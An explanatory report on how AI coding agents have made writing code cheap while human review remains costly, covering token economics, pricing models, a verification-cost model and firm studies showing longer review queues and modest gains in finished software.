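# AI Code Generation and Human Review: The Incentives and What Could Change Them

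## How code is written, reviewed and paid for

AI code generation is the use of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write and change software. The first popular tools, in 2022, completed a programmer's line of code. By 2026 programmers could hand a whole task to a coding agent, an AI system that reads a codebase (all the source files of a program), edits files, runs tests and repeats until the task is done. Most software teams also practise human review, a much older custom in which a person other than the author examines a change before it goes into the product. Coding agents have cut the cost of producing a change by far more than the cost of reviewing one. Every organisation that uses them must either set a policy on how much review to keep paying for or let the amount be settled without one.

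### From task to release

Suppose an online shop's checkout adds the wrong delivery fee whenever a customer enters a discount code. Someone describes the fault in an issue tracker, a shared list of jobs, and a developer takes it on. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual next steps on GitHub, a platform where developers store code and coordinate work on it. The developer opens a branch, a separate version of the code where changes don't affect colleagues' work, and corrects the fee calculation there. The developer saves the work in one or more commits, each a small, reversible change with a short description, and then submits a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared codebase.

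Automated checks usually run at this point. GitHub's *About pull requests* gives tests, builds and code scanning as examples. Tests catch only what somebody thought to test, so if the shop has a test for percentage discounts but none for free-delivery vouchers, a fix that breaks the vouchers will pass.

A colleague then reads the change. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works at Google. The reviewer sees a comparison of the old and new code alongside the results of automatic analysis, and comments on particular lines. The author revises the code or replies, and the reviewer approves the change once nothing is left to resolve. In Google's logs of about nine million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016, the median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of revision, and the median review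 took under four hours from start to finish.

After approval, somebody merges the pull request, which adds the change to the shared codebase. The team later packages the code as a release, with a version number and a list of what is new, and customers start using it. If the broken voucher is in that release, it is an escaped defect, a fault that passes every check and reaches users.

### What review is for

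Code review was originally meant to find mistakes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces the formal practice to Michael Fagan's code inspections at IBM in 1976, which had separate stages for preparation, an inspection meeting and rework. Today's review is lighter. Reviewers work in a web tool at a time that suits them, and review now serves other purposes as well.

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) surveyed 873 developers and testers at Microsoft about why they reviewed code. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of them. Another 39% put code improvement first, which meant making software easier to maintain through readability, consistency and the removal of dead code. Smaller groups named finding better solutions, spreading knowledge, staying aware of colleagues' work, and sharing ownership of the code. Review also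 provides accountability. Managers in the same study wanted to prevent anyone from slipping in a change unseen, and Google's process gives the owners of each part of the codebase a say over changes to it.

One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company started code review to force developers to write code that others could understand. Finding bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit. Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of code, so the knowledge was more likely to stay when somebody left.

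Review comments fit this broader account better than the idea that review is mainly a search for bugs. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by hand. Code improvements made up 29% and defects 14%, and most of the defects were small logic errors such as a wrong condition. Only five comments concerned security. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, reported similar results from Microsoft, where about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half were about long-term maintainability.

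Their title claims more than those numbers support. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that the share of comments about defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. A reviewer who leaves seven comments, one of which catches the only serious bug in the change, has caught 100% of the serious bugs even though only 14% of the comments are about defects. Some of the benefit may also not show up in comments, because people write more carefully when they know a colleague will read the result. One Microsoft manager thought the discipline of explaining code to peers mattered more than what the reviewers found.

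Still, deep faults probably often get through. The developers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said that the hard part of reviewing was understanding the change and the reason for it, and that finding defects required more understanding than almost any other goal. Reviewers who lacked that understanding looked for easy errors or commented on formatting. Czerwonka and colleagues found that authors judged only a third of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about two-thirds by the third time the reviewer reviewed it. Comments were also less useful on changes that spanned 20 or more files. So review works best when changes are small and reviewers already know the code, though reviewing is also one way they learn it.

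### Three generations of tools

AI code generation began as autocomplete. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022 as a tool that suggests the next few lines while the developer types. The developer accepts or rejects each suggestion as it appears, and so has at least glanced at every line before anyone else sees it. With autocomplete, people still do everything from the commit to the release.

Agents that work alongside the developer began to appear in early 2025. Demirer and colleagues call them synchronous. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Meanwhile, the developer watches, corrects it and approves edits. Examples include Cursor, a code editor, and Anthropic's Claude Code when it runs on the developer's own machine. The developer still decides when the work is ready to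 become a pull request.

Asynchronous agents work without supervision. In May 2025 GitHub introduced one that begins work when a developer assigns it an issue, as they would assign one to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and prepares a draft pull request, then notifies the developer. OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can also work this way. The boundary with synchronous use has blurred, since the same product may do small jobs under supervision and larger ones without it.

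When an agent working alone fixes the shop's delivery fee, nobody may read the code until the pull request. If the only person who reads it then is the developer who assigned the task, it is unclear whether the fix has been independently reviewed or the developer has approved their own work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' pull requests appear to get either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on how such cases are counted.

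None of these tools takes over the release. Demirer and colleagues found that much of the increase in code written is lost before release, and they attribute the loss to the human steps in between.

### Why agents use so many tokens

AI suppliers measure use in tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones. Input tokens are the text given to the model, and output tokens are the text it writes, including any reasoning before its answer. Output costs more because the model produces it one token at a time. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* puts the price of output at roughly five times that of input. Cached input, which the supplier has recently processed and stored, costs about a tenth of the ordinary input price.

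A language model does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next. The software around it has to send the whole conversation again each time. In a chat this matters little, since a question and its answer are short and a person types only so many of them. An agent makes a new request after nearly every action. Anthropic works through a small example, the repair of one failing test:

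1. The first request contains the standing instructions and the developer's message. The model responds by asking to read the test file.
2. The software adds that file to the conversation and sends everything again. The model asks for the file that the test covers.
3. With both files in the conversation, the model proposes an edit.
4. The software applies the edit, adds the result and sends everything again. The model asks to run the tests.
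5. The test output goes in, everything goes out once more, and the model writes a short summary.

That makes five requests for one small fix, each containing everything that came before it. If a session starts with S tokens and each step adds k more, then n requests send nS + kn(n−1)/2 input tokens in total, and the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. For example, if a session starts with 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, five requests send 70,000 tokens. Forty requests send 1.96 million, although the conversation is only 88,000 tokens long by then. Two separate sessions of 20 requests would send 1.16 million.

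*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on eight models on 500 real software issues, with four runs per model on each issue. On average, an agent's task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat of several turns, mainly because of input tokens. For the same model and issue, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. The more expensive runs did not reliably produce better results, and they tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly.

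*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's ordinary work with Claude Code, rather than benchmark tasks, in the summer of 2026. The work used nearly a billion tokens. Cached rereading made up 94.8% of them, with about 260 tokens reread for each one written. One engineer is a small sample, but the pattern follows from the way agents work.

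The discount on cached input lowers the bill considerably, but *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching does not change the number of tokens processed. As a rough illustration, if that engineer's tokens had all gone to one model at Anthropic's price ratios, and storing new text in the cache cost twice the normal input price (the top of Anthropic's range), output would make up a little under a tenth of the bill. Nearly all the rest would pay for giving the model context and keeping it available.

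### Ways of charging

Until recently, few developers had reason to think about the price of a single task, because software companies commonly sold their tools per seat, at a set price for each person with access, however much that person used them. Early AI tools used the same pricing model. GitHub's Copilot Business plan, for example, costs $19 per user per month.

A seat price gives one person access to a tool but doesn't determine how much they can use it. In a flat-rate plan, the customer pays a fixed monthly sum for use up to a limit, whatever that use costs the supplier. Each seat in Anthropic's team plans has such an allowance, with one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. Credits are units that a supplier sells or includes in a plan and deducts as the customer works. One GitHub credit is worth a cent, and GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*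 lists 1,500 credits a month with the $10 Copilot Pro plan. The model and the number of tokens determine how many credits a task uses, and unused credits expire at the end of the month. Autocomplete suggestions don't use credits on paid plans. Under pure metered billing, the customer has no allowance and pays for the tokens or credits used. Anthropic says Claude Code costs large firms an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, with nine in ten users below $30 a day.

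A firm may combine these arrangements, for example by buying seats that each include an allowance and paying by the token beyond it. Behaviour depends on what one more task costs whoever starts it. Within a flat-rate allowance, another task costs nothing extra until the user nears the limit, whereas under metered pricing every attempt adds to somebody's bill. Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions suit chatbots because a typical user consumes a predictable, bounded number of tokens, and that this assumption fails for agents. GitHub (2026) gave a similar reason for moving Copilot to credits in June 2026, saying that a quick question and an agent session lasting hours could cost the user the same.

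Machine review, in which an AI model examines a change and comments on it, approves it or blocks it, is also billed by usage; Copilot's version, for example, consumes credits. Companies pay for human review through salaries instead, and it also delays changes. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers at Google spent an average of about three hours a week on review, and Czerwonka and colleagues cite a survey figure of six. At Microsoft, the median wait for all the necessary approvals was about 24 hours.

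### Who decides how much checking to do

Formally, whoever controls a codebase's settings decides whether changes must be reviewed before they are merged. GitHub lets a project require reviews and passing checks before a merge. Without such requirements, anyone with write access can merge a pull request, according to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*. A project can also have pull requests merge automatically as soon as they meet its requirements. People skipped review before agents existed. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues sampled, about 14% of merged pull requests by human authors had no human review.

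A rule that requires approval doesn't determine how closely the reviewer reads, and a reviewer with a long queue can approve in a minute a change that deserves an hour. The amount of checking therefore depends on several people: the manager who sets the rule and the delivery dates, the developer who decides how many tasks to give to agents, and the reviewer who decides how much attention each result gets. The team that wants the change bears the generation cost, meaning the tokens and the time of the person directing the agent. Reviewers bear much of the verification cost, which is what it takes to establish that the change does what was intended. Customers who had no say in these decisions may bear the cost of an escaped defect. If a change takes little work to produce and a lot to check, who decides how much checking gets done, and what would change that decision?

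## Why generating code became cheap and checking it did not

Producing a code change now takes mainly computing power, while checking one still takes experienced people's time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a model of the whole economy on this difference. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work. Much of the model applies to software, though some parts fit better than others.

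### The two costs

The model gives every task a cost to automate, which is what it costs to have an AI agent do the work:

cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

H is the task's uncertainty, roughly how many things someone would have to measure to get it right. K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is a firm's private knowledge, such as its records of past failures. Doubling either computing power or total knowledge halves the cost of automating any task.

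Software was well suited to automation because developers had already published an enormous amount of code for models to learn from. Programming also gives fast, clear feedback, since code either compiles or doesn't and many tests pass or fail within seconds. Catalini and colleagues argue that people can automate whatever they can measure, however much training the work used to require.

Every task also has a cost to verify:

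cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the pay of the expert who checks the work, t is the delay before it becomes clear whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. The delay is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a problem. The formula multiplies pay by the whole delay, not just the minutes spent reading, because somebody remains responsible for an undiscovered mistake all that time.

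Computing power appears only in the formula for automation, so more of it makes agents cheaper without changing the cost of verification. Hiring better experts may not lower that cost either, since their pay can rise faster than their speed. An expert who works twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour raises the cost of a check by 50%.

### What people can afford to check

In the model, a firm gives a task to an agent if that costs less than paying a person to do it. The firm pays for a check only if the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it will spend to make sure the result is right. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. Only the verifiable share, the tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to check, adds to useful output in the model. Other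 automated work looks finished but may contain hidden faults, and outsiders bear part of the cost of those faults.

Suppose a firm has 100 kinds of task. Agents can do 70 of them more cheaply than people, and the firm can afford to have people check 60, but only 45 are in both groups. The measurability gap is 70 minus 60, or 10, yet there are 25 kinds of task that agents do cheaply and the firm can't afford to check. The gap understates the problem because it subtracts from those 25 the 15 kinds that people can check but agents can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and locate the danger in tasks like those 25.

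If more computing power lets agents take on another 20 kinds of task, and people can feasibly check ten of them, useful automated work rises from 45 kinds to 55, while the unchecked group grows from 25 to 35. A firm can therefore gain a great deal from agents and still accumulate a growing amount of work that it can't verify.

The same reasoning helps explain which AI products caught on first. According to the paper, the early successes were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. A developer can review an autocomplete suggestion that quickly, but not a coding agent's pull request across 30 files.

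### Four kinds of task

Tasks fall into four zones according to these two costs. The online shop with the faulty delivery fee could provide an example of a programming job in each zone, though Catalini and colleagues don't classify individual programming jobs this way.

Reformatting the shop's code so that every file has the same layout is easy to automate and practical to check, which puts it in the "safe industrial zone". An agent or a simple tool can do it in minutes. Another tool can confirm that the program's structure hasn't changed, and a person only needs to look at a few files.

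A rewrite of the payment logic could easily fall into the "runaway risk zone", where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. An agent might finish it in an afternoon with every test passing. But a mistake in splitting a refund between a gift card and a foreign credit card may go unnoticed until an accountant reconciles the books weeks later, and the few people who could spot it in the code are busy and well paid. Nothing stops the shop from using the rewrite anyway. Whether a rewrite falls into the zone depends on the budget as well as the code. A bank with more to lose might pay for the full check, and the same rewrite would then count as safe.

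Getting an old, undocumented receipt printer to work belongs in the "human artisan zone", where work is hard to automate but practical to check. Somebody has to stand at the printer and try things, but once it works anyone can see that the receipt is right. In the "pure tacit zone", work is hard to automate and impractical to check. An example is deciding whether to split a shop's software into separate services before the business expands abroad. The decision depends on plans and habits that nobody has written down, and it may take years to find out whether it was right.

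As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap to automate, and whether automating them is safe depends on how hard they are to check. If agents learn to handle the printer, that job moves into the safe zone because the result is easy to check, whereas decisions about the shop's architecture would move into the runaway zone because they are hard to check.

### What a check consists of

The model expresses the cost to verify as a single number, but in software it has several parts. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, uses "verification tax" for the total, including automated test runs, reviewers' time, security analysis, rework and faults that get through. A reviewer has to work out what the change was meant to do, read it, understand the surrounding system and think of rare cases to test. The team then has to wait for any faults that appear only when the software is in use.

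Three techniques reduce some of the work of checking code. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Types are labels that let a compiler reject certain mistakes, such as adding a price to a name, before the program runs. A formal proof is a computer-checked mathematical argument that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input.

All three help least with recovering intent, because they need somebody to have stated it already. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program might return 1, 2, 3, 4 and another 1, 3, 4. Both are reasonable readings, and only the person who asked knows which is right. Specifications can also be wrong in ways that experts miss. Expert reviewers rated one specification for finding the elements that two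 lists share as "strong", although a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

Well-chosen tests can at least make it quicker to ask users what they intended. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result they want. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The gain is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems, whose intent is much easier to state than a payment system's.

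Reviewing a change takes less time when the programming language rules out whole classes of mistake. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) compared changes that Google's Android developers wrote in C++ with changes they wrote in Rust, whose compiler prevents most errors in memory use. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google did not assign the languages at random, so other differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. Still, many of the same developers worked in both languages, and it makes sense that reviewers save time when they don't have to look for errors the compiler has already ruled out. Authors save time too. According to Bhati, an average change at Google takes its author about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it.

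Knowledge of the surrounding system is harder to replace. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes large organisations whose code spans many repositories and several languages, with test suites that are incomplete or too slow to run in full on every change. At that scale, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. Type checks will catch a call to a function that no longer exists, and tests will catch breakages in places somebody thought to test. Neither will reveal that a warehouse program reads the shop's price file at midnight and depends on its column order, unless somebody has recorded that fact.

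Proof helps most with rare cases because it covers every input, while passing tests show only that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. Having agents write more tests doesn't close that gap by itself. Bhati cites research in which many agent-written tests mostly displayed the program's behavior and checked little. At Meta, a system that generated tests filtered its own output. Of the tests it generated, 75% compiled, 57% passed reliably and only 25% covered code that the existing tests had missed.

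*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment that shows both the value and the limits of proving code correct. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. They had also proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under one gigabyte. Another agent then tested the library on more than 105 million generated inputs and found no memory faults in the library's own code. However, it found that a 156-byte file with a declared size of several exabytes could crash the archive reader, which no proof covered. It also found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on.

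The last part of checking is waiting for faults that appear only with real customers, real data or other companies' software. Proof and types reduce the number of faults that get this far. In Vander Stoep's data, Android developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. A team can also limit the damage by releasing a change to a few users first and withdrawing it if something breaks, but the team still has to wait for faults to appear.

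Formally verifying ordinary code used to be far too expensive, but the price is falling quickly. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes formal specifications for about $0.62 in model fees and uses a separate tool, Frama-C, to check the code against them. By contrast, specifying and verifying one parser by hand took five months. These figures suggest that formal verification will need much less manual labour, though they don't show what it would cost to verify an arbitrary program. Someone must still make sure that the specification describes the intended behaviour. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that expert mathematicians on one project needed a month just to state a key theorem in Lean. It adds that formal verification is still used only for a narrow set of components, such as operating-system kernels, compilers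 and cryptography.

Even when code is formally verified, people have to trust the specification and the checker. Symbolic Software (2026), which was in a public dispute with the cryptography company Cryspen, reported three bugs in Cryspen's verified code, two of them in the specification. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let a false proof appear to pass the checker. Lean's developers have written a patch for that bug. Proof is still useful because it leaves people less to check, but some of what remains requires rarer skills than ordinary code review does.

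### Where reviewers come from

Catalini and colleagues also argue that the supply of expert checkers will shrink. People become experts by doing routine work, they argue, so if agents take over that work, fewer juniors will learn to recognise what goes wrong. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, experience grows with hands-on work and deliberate practice, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year. If hands-on work halved and nothing replaced it, the stock of experience would eventually halve, and at constant wages the cost to verify would double. The decline would be slow. If a tenth of experience faded each year, for example, the stock would take about seven years to get halfway to its new level.

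In *Seeing real value from AI*, an interview with Murray, Catalini says "the ladder is breaking." The evidence so far is indirect. The paper that presents the model cites a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was mostly where AI replaces work rather than assists with it. That is consistent with fewer people starting on the ladder, but it doesn't measure how many later become competent reviewers.

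The model also assumes that checking other people's work adds nothing to experience, but this kind of learning matters in software. Microsoft reviewers studied by Czerwonka and colleagues made more useful comments when they had reviewed the same code before. Some of that improvement came from familiarity with particular files rather than general skill. Even so, a junior developer who reviews agents' changes alongside a senior colleague is probably learning something, so the loss of routine coding may do less harm than the model implies.

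The paper also argues that experts face a "codifier's curse," in which the knowledge they write down is later used to replace them. When a reviewer explains in writing why a change is unsafe, a firm can use that explanation to train or guide a model, and the paper lists code reviews as one source of such knowledge. An individual expert gains little by holding back, because a competitor can supply similar knowledge and take the pay. Something like this has already happened at Google. According to Bhati, a system there called AutoCommenter learned coding best practices and now helps enforce them for tens of thousands of developers.

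Turning expertise into automatic checks is bad for the expert's future wage, but it can reduce the work of checking. If a reviewer's recurring complaint becomes an automatic rule, nobody has to make it again. The shortage of reviewers therefore depends on whether expertise disappears faster than teams can turn it into reliable checks. The paper doesn't settle that question, because its core model leaves out how expert checking makes automation cheaper.

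### How well the model fits software

The model is theoretical and includes no estimates for software. It takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and the full formal treatment of its extensions is left to a later version. It gives a plausible direction of change, but it can't be used to estimate what share of pull requests a firm can afford to check or when that share will fall.

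Its formula for the cost to verify also has no term for the length or difficulty of a change. It gives a ten-line change and a ten-thousand-line change the same cost if they have the same feedback delay and the same reviewer. The paper mentions the expense of auditing every line of a huge AI-generated codebase, but the formula doesn't capture it. This is a serious omission for software, because a long, tangled change can take hours to understand even when its tests finish in a minute.

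A deeper problem is that verification in the model is human almost by definition. When a team turns a check into a unit test, a small automatic test of one piece of code, the check no longer counts as verification but as execution, which machines can do. The human part is then whatever nobody has yet managed to measure, which may well stay expensive but could also become small. Firms can already use computing power for some of the checking. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that having an AI model check every step of a coding agent's work cost between 2.1 and 3.9 times as much as running the agent without the checks. Catalini and colleagues also consider this approach and warn that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the agent.

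The formula also leaves out the quality of the work submitted for review. Suppose each round of review takes the same time and half of all changes pass in any given round. Ten changes then need 20 rounds on average. If agents improve so that 80% pass each round, ten changes need only 12.5 rounds, even though reviewers are no faster. Better drafts may therefore considerably reduce the time verification takes, and the Android figures are consistent with this.

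That saving can disappear if the number of changes grows. With the better agents, 20 changes would need 25 rounds, more than the original ten changes needed. However good the drafts become, each change will need at least one round unless the team decides that some changes don't need a human reviewer.

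## What happened in firms that adopted coding agents

In the largest study of firms that adopted coding agents, developers produced much more code, but the firms completed only somewhat more work, and changes took much longer to get through review. The extra changes outweighed any review time saved by better drafts.

### The Jellyfish firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software that shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records combine personnel data, coding activity on platforms such as GitHub, tasks in issue trackers such as Jira, calendar entries, and use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. This let them follow a piece of work from the first commit until it reached customers.

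Chen and Stratton use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at firms without the tool from the change at firms that adopted it. A simple before-and-after comparison would include the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Suppose a firm adopts an agent in March and its weekly pull requests rise from 100 to 140 by the summer, while a similar firm without agents goes from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is 40 minus 10, or 30 pull requests a week. Because firms adopted at different times, a late adopter can serve as the comparison for an early one.

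The method works only if both groups would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on procurement. Firms gather information, obtain security and legal approval and run small pilots, and some take far longer than others for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast they are growing. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A firm about to launch a big product might speed up its approvals, and the estimated effect of the agent would then include some of the code written for the launch.

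The estimates have changed between versions of the paper. Jellyfish described a preliminary version as covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The version of 4 August 2026 covers 718 firms and the version of 14 November covers 655. The November figures below come from Woodruff's summary in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The German podcast Software Architektur im Stream gives the same numbers of firms and engineers in *Produktivität mit KI* (2026).

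| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| People | about 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | up 30% | up 44% |
| Pull requests | up 23% | up 35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | up 13.7%, borderline significant |

The larger effects in November may reflect better agents, since the data run five months further into 2026. But the set of firms also changed, so the comparison doesn't show why the effects were larger.

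A resolved issue is a job that the team has finished and put into use, which makes it a better measure of output than the amount of code. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues, but their best estimate in the November version was 13.7%. Because these results conflict, it is safer to conclude only that firms finished somewhat more work. The average job does not seem to have become bigger. In the August version, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction did not change after adoption.

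Earlier AI assistants, such as autocomplete, had smaller effects than coding agents. In the August version, the estimated increases were 12% for lines of code, 9% for commits and 5% for pull requests, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

### Longer queues and more reviewing

Much of the extra code was held up in review. In the November version, pull requests took 56.1% longer to get from submission to approval. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the next stage took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. The August version also found that a larger share of changes needed revision, so agents had not improved drafts enough to speed up review.

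The average number of pull requests open at once equals the number that arrive each day times the average number of days each stays open. For example, if arrivals rise by 35.7% and the time to approval by 56.1%, a team would have about 2.1 times as many open pull requests as before.

Individual firms can fare much worse than the average. At the software company Assembled, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16, according to *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026), written by the company's chief technology officer. Engineers opened more pull requests but merged only slightly more, and some had dozens waiting at a time. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey,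 sells machine review and benefits from that answer. However, the Jellyfish data, which record behavior rather than opinions, also support the finding.

Firms responded by moving labour from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate in the November version that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. That increase would add nearly 80 minutes a week for somebody who reviewed for three hours, the average that Sadowski and colleagues found at Google. The number of pull requests grew almost as fast as review labour, so the effort per pull request rose by only about 6%. The 58.5% increase in the later stage of review is therefore probably mostly waiting time, for example while the author makes changes or the reviewer does other work.

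Hiring more reviewers would not clear the queue quickly, because newcomers need time to learn the code. In the November version, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted machine review tools, people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

The August version also examined employment and found no significant change. The estimate for total employment was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a cut of one engineer in eight is still possible.

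### Whether the slower reviews kept bugs out

Woodruff wrote that teams overwhelmed by AI-written code mostly approve it without real review, and that what they ship breaks more often. He withdrew both claims after reading the November version of the paper. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and their estimate was a very slight fall. Woodruff now thinks the review queue is long because reviewers are catching faults and sending changes back.

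The extra comments and revisions fit that explanation, but the evidence on bugs is weaker than the evidence on delay. Bug reports include only the problems that someone reported, and a report could concern anything from a misplaced button to a failure that took down the whole service. The study has no data on outages. Faults can also take months to surface, and firms that adopted agents in mid-2026 had had little time to find them. One of the 21 people interviewed for the study described outages caused by AI-generated commits. That person's company now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code.

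The firms also selected themselves. A company that pays for engineering analytics already tracks review times and bug reports, and it probably enforces its review rules more strictly than most. The results are good evidence that well-monitored firms can take on a lot of agent-written code without an obvious rise in reported bugs, as long as they accept slower reviews, but much weaker evidence about a start-up with six developers that doesn't require code review.

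### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied individual developers instead of firms. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub users with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. They avoided comparisons within the same year because many people who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

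The main estimates measure the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three made 180% more commits than without any of these tools, worked on 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. Their pull requests rose to about 2.5 times the previous level, and their lines of code to 17.3 times.

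These effects are much larger than those in the Jellyfish firms, partly because the Jellyfish estimates leave out the gain from earlier tools. Chen and Stratton also count a whole firm as having adopted an agent even if many of its developers rarely open it, whereas Demirer and colleagues measure people who use the tools. Both studies still show a similar pattern of large gains in code and modest gains in finished software.

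Some of the drop in releases per commit may reflect bigger releases rather than wasted code. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks has 26 releases a year, however much code goes into each one. With 2.5 times the pull requests and 1.3 times the releases, the average release could contain nearly twice as many pull requests as before.

The paper's evidence from app marketplaces makes it harder to explain the whole gap that way. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play, but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach a modest audience. The new applications may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't show which, and they exclude the internal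 software that many companies write.

### Why much more code yields little more software

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Somebody has to assemble lines of code into a working change, and somebody has to review the pull request. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher the elasticity, the more a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which is low.

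A simplified version with two equally weighted inputs shows what that implies:

output = (½ × M^r + ½ × H^r)^(1/r)

M is machine output and H is human effort, and both start at 1, so output is also 1. The exponent r equals (elasticity − 1) / elasticity, which is −3 when the elasticity is 0.25. Doubling the machine output gives

(½ × 2^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

so twice as much code raises the total by only about 21%. As M grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and the total approaches (½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Unlimited machine output therefore adds about 26%, and the first doubling has already delivered most of it. If the elasticity were 1, doubling M would add 41% and there would be no ceiling.

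Human effort matters much more once code is plentiful. Suppose a team has doubled its machine output and gained 21%. Doubling machine output again would raise the total gain to 25%, while adding 20% more human effort instead would raise it to 42%.

The gain shrinks again at each later stage. If the 26% increase feeds into another stage with the same weights and fixed human effort, that stage's output rises by about 10%. So a tool has more effect on final output the later in the process it is used. A modest improvement in how quickly people review code may increase releases more than a large improvement in how quickly agents write it.

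The equal weights are illustrative, and the real ones differ between stages. The calculation also holds human effort fixed, but the Jellyfish firms moved labour into review, which should raise the ceiling. The estimate of 0.25 comes from how quickly the gains fade between commits and releases, so it would be too low if bigger releases explain much of the fading. Human effort here includes planning and coordination as well as review. The evidence for review in particular comes from the Jellyfish data, which include waiting times.

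Chen and Stratton's own model leads to similar conclusions over a longer period. In the November version, they simulate output up to 2031. If review keeps its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% (roughly 10% a year over five years) and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4% (roughly 35% a year). These figures are too uncertain to treat as forecasts, given that the estimated effects on code rose by about half between August and November, but the gap between them gives a sense of how much a firm might gain from faster review.

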